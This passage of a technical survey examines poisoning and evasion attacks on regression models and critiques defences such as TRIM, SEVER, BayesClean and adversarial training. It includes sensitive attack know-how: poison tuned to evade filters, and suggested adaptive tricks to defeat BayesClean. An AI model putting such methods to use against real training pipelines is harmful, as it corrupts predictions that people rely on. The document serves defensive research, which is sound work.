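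The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues compare the MSE of the points that each defence kept with the MSE of the clean dataset. For bicycle rentals, the MSE is 0.015 on the clean dataset and around 10⁻¹⁹ after Proda. Removing poison can't normally make a model that much better than one trained on clean data. The kept points have a low MSE because Proda selected them for it. In the failed TRIM run, the model had an MSE of 0.13 on the points TRIM kept but 5.46 on the clean data.

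This choice of measure probably explains why Wen and colleagues disagree with Müller and colleagues about overestimating the amount of poison. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20% poison whenever the true amount is unknown, because they say this only adds computing time and even lowers the MSE slightly. But keeping fewer points almost always lowers the MSE on the points that remain. Müller and colleagues ran a better test, using separate test data, and found that overestimates do harm.

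Underestimating the proportion of poisoned points was harmful in both studies. When Wen and colleagues assumed 10% poison on the house data but the true figure was 20%, the MSE after Proda was 0.075, compared with 0.005 under the correct assumption.

### SEVER scores gradients instead of residuals

Residuals don't reliably identify poisoned points that have enough leverage to pull the regression line toward themselves. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposes scoring each point by how strongly it influences the model.

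As before, a point's gradient for squared loss is

gⱼ = (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) × (1, xⱼ)

A point far from the centre can therefore have a large gradient even if its residual is modest. For false points to move the model much, their gradients must be large and must point in roughly the same direction. SEVER looks for both properties at once. It fits the model, subtracts the average gradient from each gradient, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most (in linear algebra, the top singular vector). The score of each point is

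τⱼ = ((gⱼ − ḡ) · v)²

where ḡ is the average gradient. SEVER removes the points with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats.

TRIM usually fails to remove the false point (12,0), but SEVER removes it first. The initial fitted line is about y = 1.93 − 0.07x, and the false point's residual is 1.07 in size, against 2.36 for (4,4). But its gradient, (1.07, 12.86), is larger than the gradient of (4,4), which is (−2.36, −9.43). The false point has the highest score, 166, and (4,4) has the next highest, 94. Once SEVER removes the false point, the next fit is y = x.

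It does no better than TRIM on three copies of (4,0), where the clean point (4,4) gets the highest score, 112, and each false point scores only 35. The downward pull on the line can be split among several false points, while almost all of the upward pull has to come from (4,4).

SEVER's theory isn't meant for a poisoning fraction as high as 37.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that its error stays small when the fraction ε is small and the clean points' gradients don't vary too much in any direction. The error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to √ε, and the bound doesn't get worse as the number of features increases. However, the least-squares version requires on the order of d⁵/ε² points for d features. One of their experiments had 410 features and 3,084 points. For that many features and 10% poison, the theorem would require about 10¹⁵ points, ignoring constant factors. The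 theorem explains why the method is promising, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

That experiment used ridge regression to predict the activity of drug molecules. The researchers designed an attack that drives the model's weights to zero, so that it predicts the same value for every molecule. The poisoned points cancel the clean points' gradients at zero weights, as in the attacks on chosen models described earlier. They then tuned the attack to evade other filters, including ones that score points by loss, by distance from the average input and by gradient size alone.

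With outliers equal to 10% of the clean data, SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the model trained on clean data. The other methods had MSEs between 1.51 and 2.33. Most of them did worse than no defence because they mainly removed clean points, which increased the share of poisoned ones. When the researchers tuned the attack against SEVER instead, SEVER's error was still fairly small.

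SEVER's 1.42 is still about 15% worse than the clean result, and the best competing method was not much worse than SEVER. The experiment also gave SEVER the true fraction of poisoned points. SEVER removed a share of points equal to half that fraction in each of four rounds, so in total it removed roughly twice as many points as the attacker had added.

Diakonikolas and colleagues didn't test TRIM. They tested a similar loss-based filter, but unlike TRIM, it can't restore points it has deleted. Its failure suggests that TRIM would also perform poorly against poison with low residuals, though this evidence is indirect. They did test RANSAC, and they point out that with hundreds of features, almost every random sample large enough to fit a model contains some poison. The same problem is why Proda needs so much computation.

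### Using trusted data

The filters above use only the possibly poisoned data to decide which points to remove. A defender who has even a few points known to be correct can check the result against them. After the failed TRIM run, a single trusted point at (4,4) would have been enough to show that something was wrong, because the model predicts 0.05 there.

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) also uses trusted points to find errors. It looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would let the retrained model fit both the corrected data and the trusted points. It flags the labels it has to change as suspicious, and a person can check those records. With three copies of (4,0), raising each false label from 0 to 4 restores y = x and corrects the prediction at the trusted point.

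The main difficulty is getting the trusted data. A company can check a few dozen house prices against a public register, but establishing the right warfarin dose for a patient takes weeks of clinical monitoring. Trusted points also help only with cases like the ones they cover. If they all lie near x = 1, where the poisoned line happens to be correct, the line will fit them and the poisoning will go undetected.

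### Guarantees for individual predictions

Hammoudeh takes a different approach, which doesn't try to identify the false points at all. It limits how many predictions each of them can influence:

1. Divide the training data into T separate blocks, using a fixed rule that depends only on the point itself.
2. Train one submodel on each block.
3. Predict the median of the submodels' predictions.

Adding or deleting one point changes one block, and so at most one submodel. Hammoudeh makes the pessimistic assumption that this submodel could then predict anything at all. For least squares, this is realistic, since one unbounded point can move the model arbitrarily far. But the median of the T predictions stays below an upper limit as long as more than half of the submodels do. If T is odd and k submodels are currently at or below the limit, the number of added or deleted points that the prediction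 is certain to withstand is

R = k − (T + 1)/2

A lower limit works the same way, and the guarantee for both limits together is the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose that 11 submodels predict the following values for one input, in order:

3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, **4.0**, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.7

The median is the sixth value, 4.0. With a tolerance of 0.5, the prediction has to stay between 3.5 and 4.5. Ten submodels are at or below 4.5, so an attacker must corrupt more than 10 − 6 = 4 of them to push the prediction too high. Nine are at or above 3.5, so the attacker must corrupt more than 9 − 6 = 3 to push it too low. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay within the tolerance if the attacker adds at most three points. Three points can make five of the 11 predictions too low, but the sixth is still at least 3.6. A fourth could pull the median down to 3.4, which is outside the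 tolerance.

With 11 submodels, the guarantee covers at most five poisoned points. To withstand more, the defender needs more submodels, each trained on less data. With 1,000 clean points, withstanding 10 poisoned points takes at least 21 submodels, with about 48 clean points each. Withstanding 200 would take at least 401 submodels, with two or three clean points each, too few to fit a useful model. The best reported guarantees cover half of test predictions at 1% corruption and 30% of them at 4%. The shrinking amount of data per submodel helps explain why these guarantees stop well short of the 20% poisoning in the TRIM experiments.

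The guarantee improves if each submodel can withstand some poison. If corrupting any one submodel in the example takes two false points instead of one, the attacker needs eight points to corrupt the four submodels that would push the median too low, so the guarantee rises from three to seven. Hammoudeh's weighted version extends this to submodels that withstand different amounts of poison. Another version lets the blocks overlap. One false point can then affect several submodels, which makes finding the exact guarantee NP-hard, and the gain over separate blocks is usually small.

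Nearest-neighbour regression can itself be made resistant to poisoning. It traditionally predicts the mean label of the k training points closest to the input, and a single false label can move that mean by any amount. Hammoudeh's version predicts the median label instead. In the running example with k = 3, the neighbours of x = 2 have labels 1, 2 and 3, so the prediction is 2. One false point can replace only one of these neighbours, so the prediction stays between 1 and 3 whatever the point's position and label, but two false points at x = 2 can move the prediction anywhere.

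For many other models, nobody has a usable figure for how many inserted points they can withstand. Part of Hammoudeh's work therefore assumes an attacker who can delete training points but not add any. Such an attacker is easier to resist than one who submits false records.

Unlike the filters, this method works without the defender specifying how much poison there is. It calculates how much poison each prediction could withstand, and the defender can decide whether that is enough. A hospital might accept a dose that is safe against 10 false records but refer a dose that is safe against only two to a doctor. TRIM's theorem can't support that decision because it covers the average error over a set of clean points that the defender can't identify.

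When the true value is unknown, the defender can set the limits only around the prediction itself, so the guarantee doesn't show that the prediction is right. It means that a given number of changes to the training data can't move the prediction by more than the tolerance. If false records are already in the data, the guarantee bounds how far the prediction could be from what a clean dataset would have given. The submodels' ordinary errors add to that difference, and they are larger because each submodel has seen only a fraction of the data.

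## Poisoned points that resemble clean data

Filters flag points that fit badly, so an attacker has a reason to make false points fit well. A defender who notices poisoning can delete the false records or replace the whole training set. For this reason, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argued that an easily detected attack has no real effect, however much damage it does in theory. They reran an earlier attack on LASSO and showed that a simple outlier detector could easily catch its points, which ended up on the border of the allowed region. To make the attack harder to detect, they subtracted a penalty from the attacker's objective. In one version, the penalty became infinite once a false point was more than a set distance from its nearest neighbour in the data.

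Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks that evade several common kinds of anomaly detector. They treated evasion as a constraint that every poisoned point must satisfy. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that the region a filter rejects can have a very complicated shape, which makes the constrained optimization problem hard to solve, and that the attacker may not know which filter the victim uses. In their 2026 study of regression, they instead treat the risk of detection as a second objective that the attacker can trade off against damage.

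### Damage minus risk

The attacker solves the same bilevel problem as before, but with a different outer objective:

maximise over P: a × MSE(V, θ*) − (1 − a) × R(P)

Here, a is the stealth weight and R is the detection risk. At a = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values give more weight to avoiding detection.

The simplest choice for R would be the MSE of the false points under the clean model. But that is lowest for points exactly on the clean line, where they do no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead shift the clean line up and down by σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals, and multiply together the false points' MSEs around the two shifted lines. For a single false point with a clean residual of r, this gives (apart from a constant factor)

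R = (r² − σ²)²

The risk is zero when the point lies exactly σ above or below the clean line, a distance at which clean points are common. It is slightly higher on the line, and it grows with the fourth power of r far from the line. The paper describes the function as penalising points near these two bounds, but an attacker who minimises it will move points towards them.

For a batch of points, the formula multiplies two averages, so the risk is zero only if every point lies σ from the line on the same side. If half the points are instead σ above the line and half σ below, the risk is four times that of a batch lying on the line. At low stealth weights, this favours batches that push predictions in one direction.

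### Putting damage and risk on one scale

The MSE is a squared error, while R grows with the fourth power of an error, so one term can dominate the other without rescaling. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide R by the largest value it reaches in the damage-only attack. For each batch of poisoned points, they divide the MSE by its value just before that batch.

Suppose the five clean labels in the running example now scatter around y = x with σ = 1, with the fitted line still y = x and a clean MSE of 0.6. The attacker adds one false point at x = 4 and chooses only how far below the line to put it, up to 4.

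| Stealth weight | Best distance below the line, unscaled | Best distance, scaled | Rise in MSE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

Without scaling, the false point jumps from the edge of the allowed range to almost exactly σ from the line as soon as the attacker gives any weight to stealth, whereas with scaling it moves in gradually. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same pattern in synthetic data as poisoned points changed from outliers to inliers.

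The scaled weights are still relative to each dataset's reference values, so a weight of 0.3 can produce well-hidden points in one dataset and fairly visible ones in another.

### What stealth costs the attacker

In the table, one false point does about an eighth as much damage when the stealth weight is lowered from 1 to 0.1. In the experiments on real data, the test error of undefended models also fell as the stealth weight fell.

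Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker can make up for this by poisoning more points with smaller changes, with little extra effort. In the noisy example, four copies of the false point for a weight of 0.3 raise the MSE by 0.79, slightly more than one undisguised point does. But no number of copies of the point for a weight of 0.1 can match the undisguised point, because the line can't move past the false points, which limits the rise to 0.66.

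Adding more poisoned points than an attack needs could also make it easier to detect. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tests this hypothesis for backdoors in image classifiers. One well-known backdoor, BadNets, reached an effectiveness of 0.93 and a detectability of 0.96. However, detectability rose little further once an attack worked almost perfectly. These results apply only loosely to regression, because the detectors search the trained model for a hidden trigger pattern, which indiscriminate attacks on regression models don't have.

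The risk function also ignores how unusual a false point's features are. It depends only on the residual, so a point at x = 4 counts as just as stealthy as one at x = 2 with the same residual, although it does 1.7 times as much damage in the running example. An attacker who also optimises the features therefore has an incentive to choose unusual inputs. A check on distances between records, like the one in Frederickson and colleagues' penalty, might catch points that a residual filter would miss.

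### Why filters discard honest data

Suppose a clean dataset has ten records, one with y = x + 1 and one with y = x − 1 for each integer x from 0 to 4. The fitted line is y = x, and every residual has size 1. The attacker adds five false points, one with y = x − 1 for each x, each an exact copy of a clean record.

With no defence, the fitted line drops from y = x to y = x − 1/3, and the MSE on the clean records rises from 1 to 1.11. The five clean records above the line now have residuals of 1.33, while the poisoned points and the other clean records have absolute residuals of 0.67. If the defender correctly sets the number of clean points in TRIM to ten out of fifteen, TRIM drops the five clean records above the line and keeps all the poisoned points. The refitted line is y = x − 1, and the clean MSE is 2.

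Running TRIM from many starting subsets wouldn't help here because the wrong answer is also the global optimum. The ten points TRIM keeps lie exactly on a line and have a loss of zero, while the clean data have a loss of 1. SEVER, which scores gradients, also errs, giving its three highest scores to clean records.

A filter that must remove a fixed number of points will remove clean ones if the poisoned points fit the model better. The clean points it removes are mostly those that were keeping the regression line from shifting toward the poisoned points, so each round of filtering can make the model worse.

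Carnerero Cano's thesis defines poisonability as the number of poisoned points at which the clean and poisoned points have the same average error on the poisoned model. Above that number, the poisoned points fit better on average than the clean ones, so the assumption behind most filters fails. In the noisy five-point example, passing this threshold takes three copies of the undisguised point but only two of the point for a weight of 0.1. A stealthy attacker does less damage per point but needs fewer points to mislead a filter.

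### The 2026 experiments

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested stealth weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 against TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression. The training sets ranged from 253 records with 13 features (Boston house prices) to 9,868 records with 16 features (household energy use). They attacked linear regression on all four datasets, and neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. Because the attacker didn't know the defence, the attacker optimised the poison against an undefended model.

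They score each defence by its test defence gain, the percentage by which it lowers the undefended model's test error:

gain = 100 × (MSE without defence − MSE with defence) / MSE without defence

A defence that cuts the MSE from 0.8 to 0.6 has a gain of 25%, and one that raises it to 1.2 has a gain of −50%. In the fifteen-point example, TRIM's gain is −80%. The gain is relative, so a defence could have a gain of 50% against a severe attack and still leave the model too inaccurate to use.

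At a stealth weight of 0.1, most defences had negative gains, meaning the victim would have been better off with no defence. Huber regression did poorly at every stealth weight on all datasets except household energy use. Results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences generally did worse for the networks than for linear regression, and the undefended networks also had larger errors than the undefended linear models.

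Even when the attacker made no attempt to hide (a stealth weight of 1), some defences helped only at low poisoning fractions, for example below 15%, and raised the error at higher ones. This is a more serious result for defenders, because TRIM and SEVER were designed for this kind of attack.

Part of the negative gain may come from how the researchers set the filters rather than from the poison's resemblance to clean data. Because they tested poisoning fractions up to 45%, they set the filters to reject 40% of the points in every test. When only 5% of the data is poisoned, such a filter has to discard many clean points even if it finds every poisoned one. Müller and colleagues had already shown that overestimating the amount of poison raises TRIM's test error. The setting can't explain all of the negative gain, since the same filters helped against non-stealthy attacks at low poisoning fractions,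 where the overestimate was largest. A stealthy attack also leaves the undefended error lower, so the same absolute loss from discarding clean data becomes a larger negative percentage.

The study did not include iTrim, which would have been a useful comparison because it estimates how many points to remove.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning fraction. It uses Bayesian linear regression. Instead of a single set of coefficients, this method produces a probability distribution over coefficients, and so gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean. For an input x, the predictive variance is

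σ²(x) = 1/β + xᵀΣx

The first term is the estimated label noise. The second comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, whose covariance matrix is Σ, and is larger for unusual inputs.

If the noise level were fixed in advance, adding data could only shrink this variance. BayesClean learns the noise level from the data, so points that don't follow the clean pattern raise the estimate and widen the variance. The defence then works as follows:

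1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, including any poison.
2. Compute the predictive mean μ and standard deviation σ(x) for every training point.
3. Accept points within c₁ standard deviations of their predicted value, flag those between c₁ and c₂, and reject the rest.
4. Train the final model on the points that remain.

The number of points BayesClean rejects therefore depends on the data. It can keep more points as the band widens, whereas TRIM has to remove a fixed number even when every remaining point looks ordinary.

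(The printed acceptance rule compares |y| with |μ + c₁σ|. With μ = 3 and c₁σ = 1, that would accept any label from −4 to 4. The paper's wording and diagrams both describe a band around the prediction, so this is probably a slip.)

In a synthetic test, TRIM began to miss some poisoned points at about 24% poison, even though it was given their true number, while BayesClean was still filtering them out at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with the other filters against undisguised attacks and at low poisoning fractions. When more than roughly 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned, it beat most of the alternatives, including when the attack was disguised, and its gain was steadier and sometimes rose as the poison increased.

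DUTI also did well, but it had the advantage of using trusted records. It did badly on Boston house prices, where it had only 8 trusted records for 13 features; the other datasets had 48 to 296. BayesClean filters the data with a linear model even when the model being defended is a neural network. It was competitive in most of the neural network tests too, although negative gains showed that the networks were harder to defend.

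The comparison with Proda is weak evidence of how well Proda can perform, because the researchers used groups of only five points to reduce the running time. Proda needs groups of 14 points for the smallest dataset and 89 for the loan data.

More generally, BayesClean is hard to compare with the other filters. In the experiments, c₁ was 0.5 and c₂ was 1.5, and the researchers rejected the flagged points as well, so the effective limit was half a standard deviation. If clean residuals follow a normal distribution, about 62% of them fall outside that limit, so BayesClean may discard more clean points than filters with a 40% quota. This needn't ruin the model, since removing clean points evenly from both sides of a line leaves the line roughly where it was. But the results can't separate the benefit of using predictive variance from the effect of removing more points.

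BayesClean also can't protect a model from poison that is indistinguishable from clean data. In the fifteen-point example, with a limit of one standard deviation, it would reject the same five clean records as TRIM. With a limit of 1.5 standard deviations, it would reject nothing, for a gain of zero, which is still much better than −80%.

The attacks in the study were not adapted to any defence. TRIM and SEVER failed even so, and an attacker who knew about them could presumably do more harm. The evidence for BayesClean is weaker, because the risk function draws stealthy points towards one standard deviation from the clean line, and BayesClean rejects points more than half a standard deviation from its own line. An attacker who knew this could replace σ in the risk function with a smaller value, or use early batches of poison to widen the band of points that BayesClean accepts before adding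 later ones. Nobody seems to have tested either approach.

No other research group appears to have replicated the experiments either. Carnerero Cano's thesis reports similar conclusions about the attack and the defence, but it is an earlier version of the same work.

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* gives some independent support to the broader idea that harmful points needn't be outliers. It proves that, when a model predicts a key's position in a sorted list, the most damaging single false key is always right next to a legitimate one. In one example, the legitimate keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and adding the best false key, 12, raises the MSE from 0.13 to 0.30. The mechanism is specific to this setting, though, because each inserted key changes the correct position of every key after it, whereas a false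 record in ordinary regression doesn't alter the labels of honest ones.

### How much of the data can an attacker control?

Stealth makes the poisoning fraction more important. *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), an earlier version of their work on reachable models, reports that attacks on popular models become effective only when the poisoning ratio exceeds a threshold. Linear regression has no such threshold if the attacker can use extreme values, but a stealthy attacker avoids them. BayesClean's main advantage also appears only at high fractions. If attackers can't control more than a few per cent of the data, stealthy attacks are much less dangerous and BayesClean is less necessary.

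The older view is that attackers usually can't control a large share of the training data, which is one reason Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 20%. In the warfarin data, for example, reaching 20% would take about 12 of the 59 contributors, if each supplied an average amount, and they would all have to collude or be hacked separately.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply with the case of identical sensors, where one shared flaw can give an attacker access to all of them. The attacker could then choose what fraction of the data to poison, up to the share of devices with the flaw, and could poison more points so that each needs a smaller change. Müller and colleagues describe another route that doesn't depend on the number of contributors. If a company collects its data automatically from the web, an attacker only has to put false records where the crawler will find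 them.

The sensor argument is plausible but fits the experiments poorly. Of the four datasets, only household energy use obviously comes from connected devices. An attacker would need some other way to poison 30% of the loan or heart disease records. The attacker in the experiments can also change both features and labels, while someone who controls temperature sensors may have no access to the quantity the model predicts. The attacker also knows the entire training set, which is well beyond what controlling a third of the devices would reveal.

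Jagielski and colleagues also stopped at 20% because heavier poisoning may make an accurate model impossible to learn. That limits the defender but gives an attacker no reason to stop. The fifteen-point example, with a poisoning fraction of 33%, shows how the data can become insufficient to identify the right model. The wrong line fits ten points perfectly, and nothing in the data marks the other five as clean. A defender in that position needs information from outside the training set, such as trusted measurements or a record of which device supplied each point.

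## Altering the inputs of a trained regression model

Removing poison from the training data doesn't protect a model against evasion. The damage from false inputs depends on how sensitive the model is to them, which we can calculate exactly for a linear model.

### How far a linear prediction can move

Suppose the attacker can raise or lower each feature by at most e. Changing feature j by δⱼ moves the prediction by wⱼδⱼ. To push the prediction up as far as possible, the attacker adds e to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts e from every feature with a negative one. The largest possible shift is therefore

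e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

With weights of (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and e = 0.1, the attacker changes the features by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the prediction rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.1. Reversing the signs of these changes lowers it by 0.1. Neither shift depends on the original input.

Small changes add up when a model has many features. If each of 275 features has a weight of magnitude 0.02, changing every feature by 0.1 can move the prediction by 0.55.

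The attacker's limit can take other forms. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) describes the general rule in terms of dual norms: each way of measuring the change to the inputs has a matching way of measuring the weights. For the three weights above:

| What the limit of 0.1 applies to | Largest shift | Best use of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature separately | 0.100 | Change every feature by 0.1 |
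| The straight-line distance moved | 0.062 | Change features in proportion to their weights |
| The sum of all the changes | 0.050 | Change only the feature with the largest weight |

### One change for everyone, or one for each input

An attacker who controls a single shared source, such as a feed of distances to the nearest station, may have to apply the same change to every input. This makes some predictions more accurate, as does poisoning that shifts every prediction equally. An attacker who controls each input separately can push every prediction further from the truth by raising those that are too high and lowering those that are too low.

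The table compares the two attacks on four cases, using the same three-feature model and a shift of 0.1.

| | True minus predicted value | Size of error after raising every prediction | Size of error after choosing the direction for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Case B | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Case C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Case D | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| MSE | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.0425 |
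| Coverage at a tolerance of 0.12 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The fixed change nearly doubles the MSE but leaves coverage at 50%, because B is no longer covered and C now is. Choosing the direction separately for each input raises every absolute error by exactly 0.1. In general, shifting each prediction by s in the direction that increases its error raises the MSE by s² + 2s × (the average absolute error), while a fixed shift of s raises it by only s² if the residuals average zero.

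Evasion can therefore make literally every output inaccurate if it shifts each prediction away from the true value by more than the tolerance. To do this, the attacker has to control every input and know whether each prediction is above or below the true value. The second condition is hard to meet because people use a model when they don't know the true value. Without that knowledge, the attacker needs the same larger shift as a poisoner who moves every prediction equally.

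All of this assumes that changing the input does not change the true value. That is reasonable if an owner falsely reports an extra bathroom, but actually adding one also changes what the house is worth.

### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to inputs that have the attacker's changes already in them. With a linear model and a per-feature limit, the defender doesn't need to simulate the attacker. The worst error on point i is |rᵢ| + eS, where rᵢ is the ordinary residual and S is the sum of the absolute weights, so training minimises

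(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + eS)² = MSE + 2eS × (average absolute error) + e²S²

The extra terms penalise the absolute sizes of the weights, as LASSO does, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) finds that they also tend to push weights to exactly zero.

Adversarial training changes the line fitted to the five points on y = x only when e exceeds 1.2. Up to that value it returns y = x, as OLS does, and an attacker with e = 0.3 can still cause an error of 0.3 on every input. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* proves more generally that if a model can fit the training data perfectly, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights for every e below some threshold. LASSO and ridge only approach such a fit as their penalties shrink to zero.

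Above the threshold, the model becomes less sensitive to its input but less accurate without an attack. At e = 1.5, the slope falls to about 0.31. The worst-case MSE drops from 2.25 to 1.94, but the MSE without an attack rises from 0 to 0.96. From e ≈ 1.67 upward, the best response is the flat line y = 2, which does not depend on the input.

Adversarial training is more useful when features overlap. Suppose two columns record the same distance. Weights of (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical predictions on unaltered data, but an attacker who can alter both columns can move the first model's prediction twice as far. Both sets of weights have the same loss in ordinary training, but the second has a lower loss in adversarial training.

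### Sellers who want a higher price

Benfield and colleagues designed a defence against a different attacker, a homeowner or wine producer who lies to get a better valuation. This attacker has a target value for each input and tries to bring the prediction as close to that target as possible, so the attack isn't purely indiscriminate. A large overshoot is a failure for the attacker even though it would raise the MSE.

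The defence is a bilevel problem with the roles reversed from poisoning. The defender chooses the weights at the outer level, and the attacker then alters some records at the inner level. Many different alterations can produce the same prediction, so the defender pessimistically assumes that the attacker picks whichever of its equally good options hurts the model most.

The researchers tested this on wine quality scores and on the sale prices of 414 houses. They altered 10% of the test records, aiming for values two standard deviations above the truth. Their model had a lower MSE than ordinary linear regression and an older pessimistic method, but only when the simulated attacker was fairly weak. It did best when the attacker could alter just one wine record or two house records during training. With many more, the MSE rose to roughly that of ordinary regression.

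The attacker must keep the cosine similarity between the true and falsified records above a threshold, such as 0.95. This limit is looser than it looks, because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between features, so multiplying every feature by the same positive number leaves it at 1. Since the model has no constant term, multiplying every feature by 1.2 raises a positive prediction by 20%.

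Benfield and colleagues also suggest that features the attacker barely changed, such as a wine's chloride content, may be especially vulnerable because falsifying them slightly was enough. A less worrying explanation is that the model may hardly use these features, since an efficient attacker on a linear model makes the largest changes where the weights are largest.

### Following the gradient of a neural network

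A neural network has no single set of weights that links its inputs to its output, but over a short distance it behaves roughly like a linear model:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

For a nonlinear model f, the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of a linear model's weights. It lists how fast the output changes with each feature at the input x. If the attacker can change each feature by at most e, the best change is e times the sign of each gradient entry, which moves the prediction by about e times the sum of the entries' absolute values. Unlike a linear model's weights, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so an attacker with the same limit can do a lot of damage to some predictions and very little to others.

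Most attacks use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size e in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the allowed range, much as a poisoner does when optimising a false point.

Squared error causes a problem here. Its gradient is

2(f(x) − y) × ∇f(x)

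which is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right. Take the model f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the true value is 1. FGSM finds a gradient of zero and leaves the input alone. But raising x to 1.1 would give a prediction of 1.21, and lowering it to 0.9 would give 0.81. The attack fails on a perfect prediction, which an indiscriminate attacker would particularly want to spoil.

The attacker can avoid this by using the gradient of the output instead of the loss. They find the changes that raise and lower the prediction most, then keep whichever gives the larger error. In the example, the output's gradient is 2, so the approximation gives a shift of 0.2 either way, and the true shifts are 0.21 and 0.19. Starting PGD from a random nearby point also helps, since the loss gradient there is usually not zero.

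FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a nearly correct prediction doesn't weaken it, and exactly correct predictions are rare. Attacks whose step size depends on the size of the gradient are weakened more often, because small prediction errors produce small steps.

### Penalising unstable outputs

*Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) proposed an early defence for neural networks. It penalises a network whose output changes too much between a training point and random points near it. The limit depends on the nearest other training point. If the two training points' labels differ by 1, the output may change by up to 1 in that neighbourhood without penalty.

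In the running example, the nearest neighbour of (2,2) is 1 away and its label differs by 1. Within a neighbourhood of radius 1, the defence never penalises the model y = x, but it penalises a model with a slope of 1.5 at any distance above about 0.67. The defence therefore lets the model keep the slope needed to fit the data, unlike a plain penalty on the gradient.

The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on six prediction tasks and let the attacker change each standardised feature by up to 0.1. These are the MSEs for four of the tasks:

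| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Stability penalty, clean | Stability penalty, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT image in the body | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |

The stability penalty had the lowest error under PGD on five of the six tasks. On one of the five, predicting the decay of a ship's turbine, its error was only about 4% lower than with no defence, far less than the variation between training runs. On the sixth task, the malware data, a gradient penalty did better, with an MSE of 0.157.

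For house prices, the penalty halved the error under attack and barely raised the error without one. For CT images, it raised the error without an attack by about 54%. For murders, most of the improvement has little to do with attacks, since the error without an attack also fell sevenfold.

The defender knew the size of the attack and tuned the defence against PGD, and the study didn't compare the penalty with adversarial training. The study is now mostly of historical interest as an attempt to design a defence for regression instead of borrowing one from classification. Its results for undefended models also suggest that the linear approximation can be very good for small networks. On the house data, one FGSM step raised the MSE to 48.3, almost as much as ten PGD steps did.

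### Forecasts that share their inputs

A forecasting model predicts future values of a series from a window of recent ones. The window slides forward as new readings arrive, so the same reading appears in many successive inputs. An attacker who treats each input separately will want to change that reading differently from one input to the next, but once a false reading is in the record, the attacker can't change it again without someone noticing.

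Suppose the readings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model forecasts the next one by doubling the latest reading and subtracting the one before it. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.1 can make the forecast 0.3 too high by raising the latest reading by 0.1 and lowering the previous one by 0.1. At the next step, however, the raised reading becomes the previous one, and the attacker would now want it lowered.

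How much the need for consistency limits an attacker depends on the kind of error they want. An error-specific attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can do no better in the long run than add 0.1 to every reading, which raises each forecast by only 0.1. An error-generic attacker, who accepts errors in either direction, can alternately add and subtract 0.1, which makes every forecast wrong by 0.3. Here, the need for consistency reduces the damage an error-specific attacker can do by two thirds and doesn't limit an error-generic one.

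Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, built this constraint into an attack that gives each reading a single change of at most 10% of its value. The attack computes the change over ten rounds, each time adding up the loss gradients from all the windows that contain the reading. The researchers tested it on four neural forecasters that predicted the next 96 steps from the previous 96.

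| Dataset | Average clean MSE | Rise with full access to the model | Rise when designed on a different model | Best rival, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 0.408 | 10.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Electricity consumption | 0.204 | 25.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Road traffic | 0.570 | 9.5% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

These effects are modest. A 10.9% rise in MSE means the typical error grows by about 5%. iTransformer accounts for much of the larger figure for electricity consumption. Its MSE rose by 55.6%, while the MSEs of the other three models rose by 15% to 24%.

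The comparison with rival attacks is also somewhat unfair, because those attacks create a separate change for each window, and Su and colleagues made them consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading. Some of the adapted attacks improved the forecasts, and one lowered the SegRNN model's error on traffic forecasts by nearly 4%.

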